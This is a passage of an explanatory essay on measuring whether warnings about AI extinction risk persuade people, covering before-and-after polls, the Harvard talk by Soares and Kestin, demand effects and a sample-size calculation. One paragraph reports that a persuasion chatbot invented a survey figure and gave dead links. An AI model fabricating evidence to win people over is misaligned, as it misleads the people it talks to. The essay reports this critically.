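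Someone who already fears AI can likewise answer "much more concerned" to mean "very concerned". Graham and Coppock suggest a two-part question that asks people for their opinion now, and then for what they would have said without the information. In the 20 comparisons covered by *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*, the direct question showed a change in the opposite direction from the experiment 12 times, and the two-part question 3 times. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* reports a similar test on a new COVID variant, in which 39% said they had become more concerned when asked directly, compared with 17% when asked in two parts. The two-part question is therefore better for a speaker who can survey people only once, but it still relies on people guessing correctly what they would have said.

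In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, Mikhail Samin (2025) announced a chatbot that argues that AI could kill everyone. Users could rate its answers on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind", and the first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and a mean of 4.46. Samin and a commenter both mention scores out of 10, which would put the typical rating halfway up the scale.

A rating of zero is also ambiguous, since one came from someone who already agreed with the chatbot. Samin worried most that people who leave ratings may not be typical users. The average rating fell after he posted the chatbot on a forum where many readers already worry about AI, and it was higher among people who came through advertisements. A commenter complained that the chatbot had invented a survey figure and given dead links. Samin accepted that it sometimes makes up such details, but said most conversations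 were about the arguments. Someone convinced by an invented figure could give the chatbot the same high rating as someone convinced by a sound argument.

### Asking the same question twice

A reader suggested asking people the same question before and after they used the chatbot, and Samin liked the idea. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, had already tested articles and videos this way. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards, but nobody checked how long the change lasted.

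The Observatory also asked people to list likely causes of extinction, and counted a message as effective for anyone who added AI to the list or moved it up. By that measure, the messages worked on 40% of people on average. But the count ignored anyone who moved AI down. If a message changed nobody's mind, but people answered so carelessly that 20% ranked AI higher the second time and 20% ranked it lower, the rule would record a success rate of 20%. When a commenter raised this objection, Otto replied that the full paper also examined average changes in people's estimates.

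### The Harvard event

The most detailed before-and-after survey of a live warning comes from a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

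Attendees answered an anonymous poll before and after the event. The poll question, about extinction or permanent loss of power, came from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, with the added assumption that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

Among those 89, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number. The median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares report the midpoints. 54 people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

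People who had heard less about the subject moved more.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about it before. The pattern makes sense, since newcomers were hearing most of the arguments for the first time. However, the poll asked about familiarity only after the event, and people whom Soares had just persuaded may have decided that they hadn't known much before. The experts' result comes from two people out of ten, which is too few to interpret. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found some of the counterarguments more convincing, but the two could have had other reasons.

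The audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median estimate was ten times the researchers' 5%, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how people who would never attend such a talk would respond.

We also don't know how the event affected the 40 people who answered only beforehand. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first poll was (89 × 6.4) ÷ 129, or about 4.4 points. The rise would disappear only if those 40 people had lowered their estimates by about 14 points on average. That seems unlikely, but some of them may have left early because they thought the talk was nonsense.

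Kestin and Soares calculate that the data, 29 rises and 6 falls, are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their estimates than if rises and falls were equally common. This is good evidence that the difference wasn't luck, but not that the arguments caused it, because the ratio would be the same if people had raised their answers to please the speaker.

The event had no control group. Little else can have happened to the audience in an hour, so this matters less than it would over a month. But spending an hour thinking about extinction, or answering the question a second time, might change people's answers whatever the speaker says. The organisers could have let half of those who signed up attend one evening and the other half a week later, and polled everyone before the second talk. With 90 people in each half, they could have reliably detected an effect of about 0.4 standard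 deviations.

Soares was testing his own talk and Kestin was testing his own event, so both had reason to hope for a good result. But they published the exact questions, reported the fall among experts, and discussed most of these weaknesses themselves, including the social pressure on people who had just listened to Soares.

### Saying what the speaker wants to hear

That social pressure can produce a demand effect, as the reading packet on severe risks may have done. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), Jonathan de Quidt and two co-authors hinted to participants which behaviour they hoped for, to see how large such effects can get. Their estimated limits on the effect averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 standard tasks. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested over 12,000 people for *Demand effects in survey experiments* and found that online survey experiments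 were robust to the problem. A recent review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), also concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

These findings are less reassuring about answers given in a lecture hall. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses another explanation for Mummolo and Peterson's result, based on work by Gaurav Sood. Online participants may not give the researcher the answers he wants because they aren't paying enough attention to work out what those are. The Harvard audience had been listening to Soares for an hour and knew what he hoped they would conclude. Letting people answer anonymously reduces the pressure to agree with the speaker but doesn't remove it.

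Asking the same question beforehand could add to the problem by telling people what the study is about. A 2021 paper by Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston found little distortion and recommended asking twice whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with fairly practised survey-takers. Asking beforehand is still worthwhile in a large experiment because it makes the estimated effect more precise.

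### Random assignment

If researchers randomly decide who receives a warning, the groups should differ only in the warning and by chance. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes such an experiment, which Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of four groups, which read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. About 9% of its readers called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But they also found the article less credible, and readers of the hopeful article supported regulation at least as strongly.

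Because there was a control group, we can be fairly confident that the articles caused these differences. We can't be sure that fear did, since there was only one article of each kind and they may have differed in other ways. Johanna also measured what people intended to do, not what they did, and she warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons where there is no real effect, and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive in each, there is a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

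Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects, because only the people who read the warning can guess that they are supposed to be alarmed. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an experiment designed to deal with this. It tested whether people would support science funding more after using an AI tool to write a story about how cuts might affect them, for example by delaying their own medical appointment. One comparison group used the tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Another read a moving story about a girl whom doctors had cured of cancer, so they could also guess that the researchers favoured science. The researchers registered their four hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a lucky result afterwards.

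### A test Ruth could run

Suppose Ruth records a three-minute version of her speech about chatbots and superintelligence. She recruits people online and randomly assigns half to watch the speech and half to watch a neutral video of the same length about the history of chess computers. Everyone then answers the same questions about AI and sees the same link for emailing their MP. A month later, she contacts both groups again.

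| What Ruth wants to know | What she asks or counts | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did they pay attention? | "What is the speaker afraid of?" | They say "job losses" |
| Did they understand? | True-or-false questions about how companies train AI and what has gone wrong | They do no better than the neutral group |
| Do they believe it? | Their own estimate of the risk, with the same outcome, period and condition as hers | Their estimates don't move, or go far above hers |
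| Does it matter to them? | "What are the country's biggest problems?", as the first question a month later | They mention AI no more than the neutral group does |
| Did they act? | Emails sent through the link | Many say they will write and few do |
| Did she seem honest? | "Was the speaker trying to mislead you?", asked before and after she explains why she began with chatbots | Their trust falls after the explanation |

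The last question makes the earlier test for manipulation measurable. Ruth can't ask the neutral group about her honesty, so she would learn more by comparing two versions of her speech. The question measures only whether listeners think she is honest, so a practised liar might do well on it.

She needs to decide how small an effect she cares about before she recruits anyone. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the neutral group to about its 58th percentile. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, while accepting a 5% chance of a false positive if the speech does nothing, she needs the following number of people in each group:

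n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 390

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the effect she wants to detect would quadruple the number of people she needs. If she expects 30% of them to ignore the follow-up survey, she would need to start with about 560 per group. Asking for their estimates before the warning as well would reduce the number she needs. For example, if people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.7, about 200 completed follow-ups per group would be enough.

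Wilson paid about $126 for 80 online participants who spent three minutes each, or roughly $1.57 a person. At that price, 780 people would cost a little over $1,200, but Ruth would pay more because her survey would take longer and include a follow-up. A local group could share the cost with several others that use the same speech.

Counting emails requires more participants because so few people send them. If 3% of the neutral group write to their MP, 390 people per group would give Ruth an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if her speech raised that share to about 7.5%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 6%, she would need about 745 per group. Asking people whether they *would* write may mislead her, because such promises were a poor guide to who signed Battiston and colleagues' petition.

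Ruth also needs to keep the neutral group for the follow-up, because opinions about AI are changing anyway. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans, without mentioning AI, to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 24% named AI in December 2025 and 34% did later in 2026. If Ruth had shown everyone her speech that winter and surveyed them again in the autumn, she might have credited the speech with a change caused by the summer's news.

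A demand effect of 0.13 standard deviations would be about two-thirds of the effect she hopes to detect, so a small rise in concern straight after the speech would be weak evidence that it worked. She could add a third group who watch an equally earnest warning about AI and jobs, since they would also guess that the researcher wants them to worry. The result would be more convincing if it lasted a month and came with more emails.

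### Too much alarm

Most of these studies count any increase in concern as a success, but a speaker can frighten people more than she thinks the evidence justifies. If people who watch Ruth's speech leave with an average estimate of 40% when hers is 15%, she has misled them, even if every sentence was true. The Harvard audience's median was 50% before Soares spoke. The question they answered had no time limit, so their median isn't strictly comparable to Ruth's estimate, but if they had meant within twenty years, an honest talk by Ruth should have lowered their median.

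She should look at the spread of people's answers as well as the average. If eight people say 2% and two say 67%, the average is 15%, but nobody holds her view. Eight have dismissed her warning and the other two may be losing sleep, so the follow-up should ask about distress.

Understanding needs its own questions because fear and confidence can rise without it. At Harvard, the confidence of people who had known only a little about the subject rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but the poll didn't test whether they could explain the argument or a good objection to it. Ruth could include these statements:

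- The speaker thinks AI will probably kill everyone within twenty years. (False)
- Her estimate assumes that nobody reins in the companies. (True)
- Someone ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. (False)
- Some AI experts think the risk is much lower than she does. (True)

Her speech to the parents doesn't mention that experts disagree, so many viewers would have to guess the last answer. If they get it wrong, she should add a sentence about the disagreement. If they get the first answer wrong, she can say plainly that she thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen. Then she should test the new version on different people and keep the change even if fewer of them email their MP.
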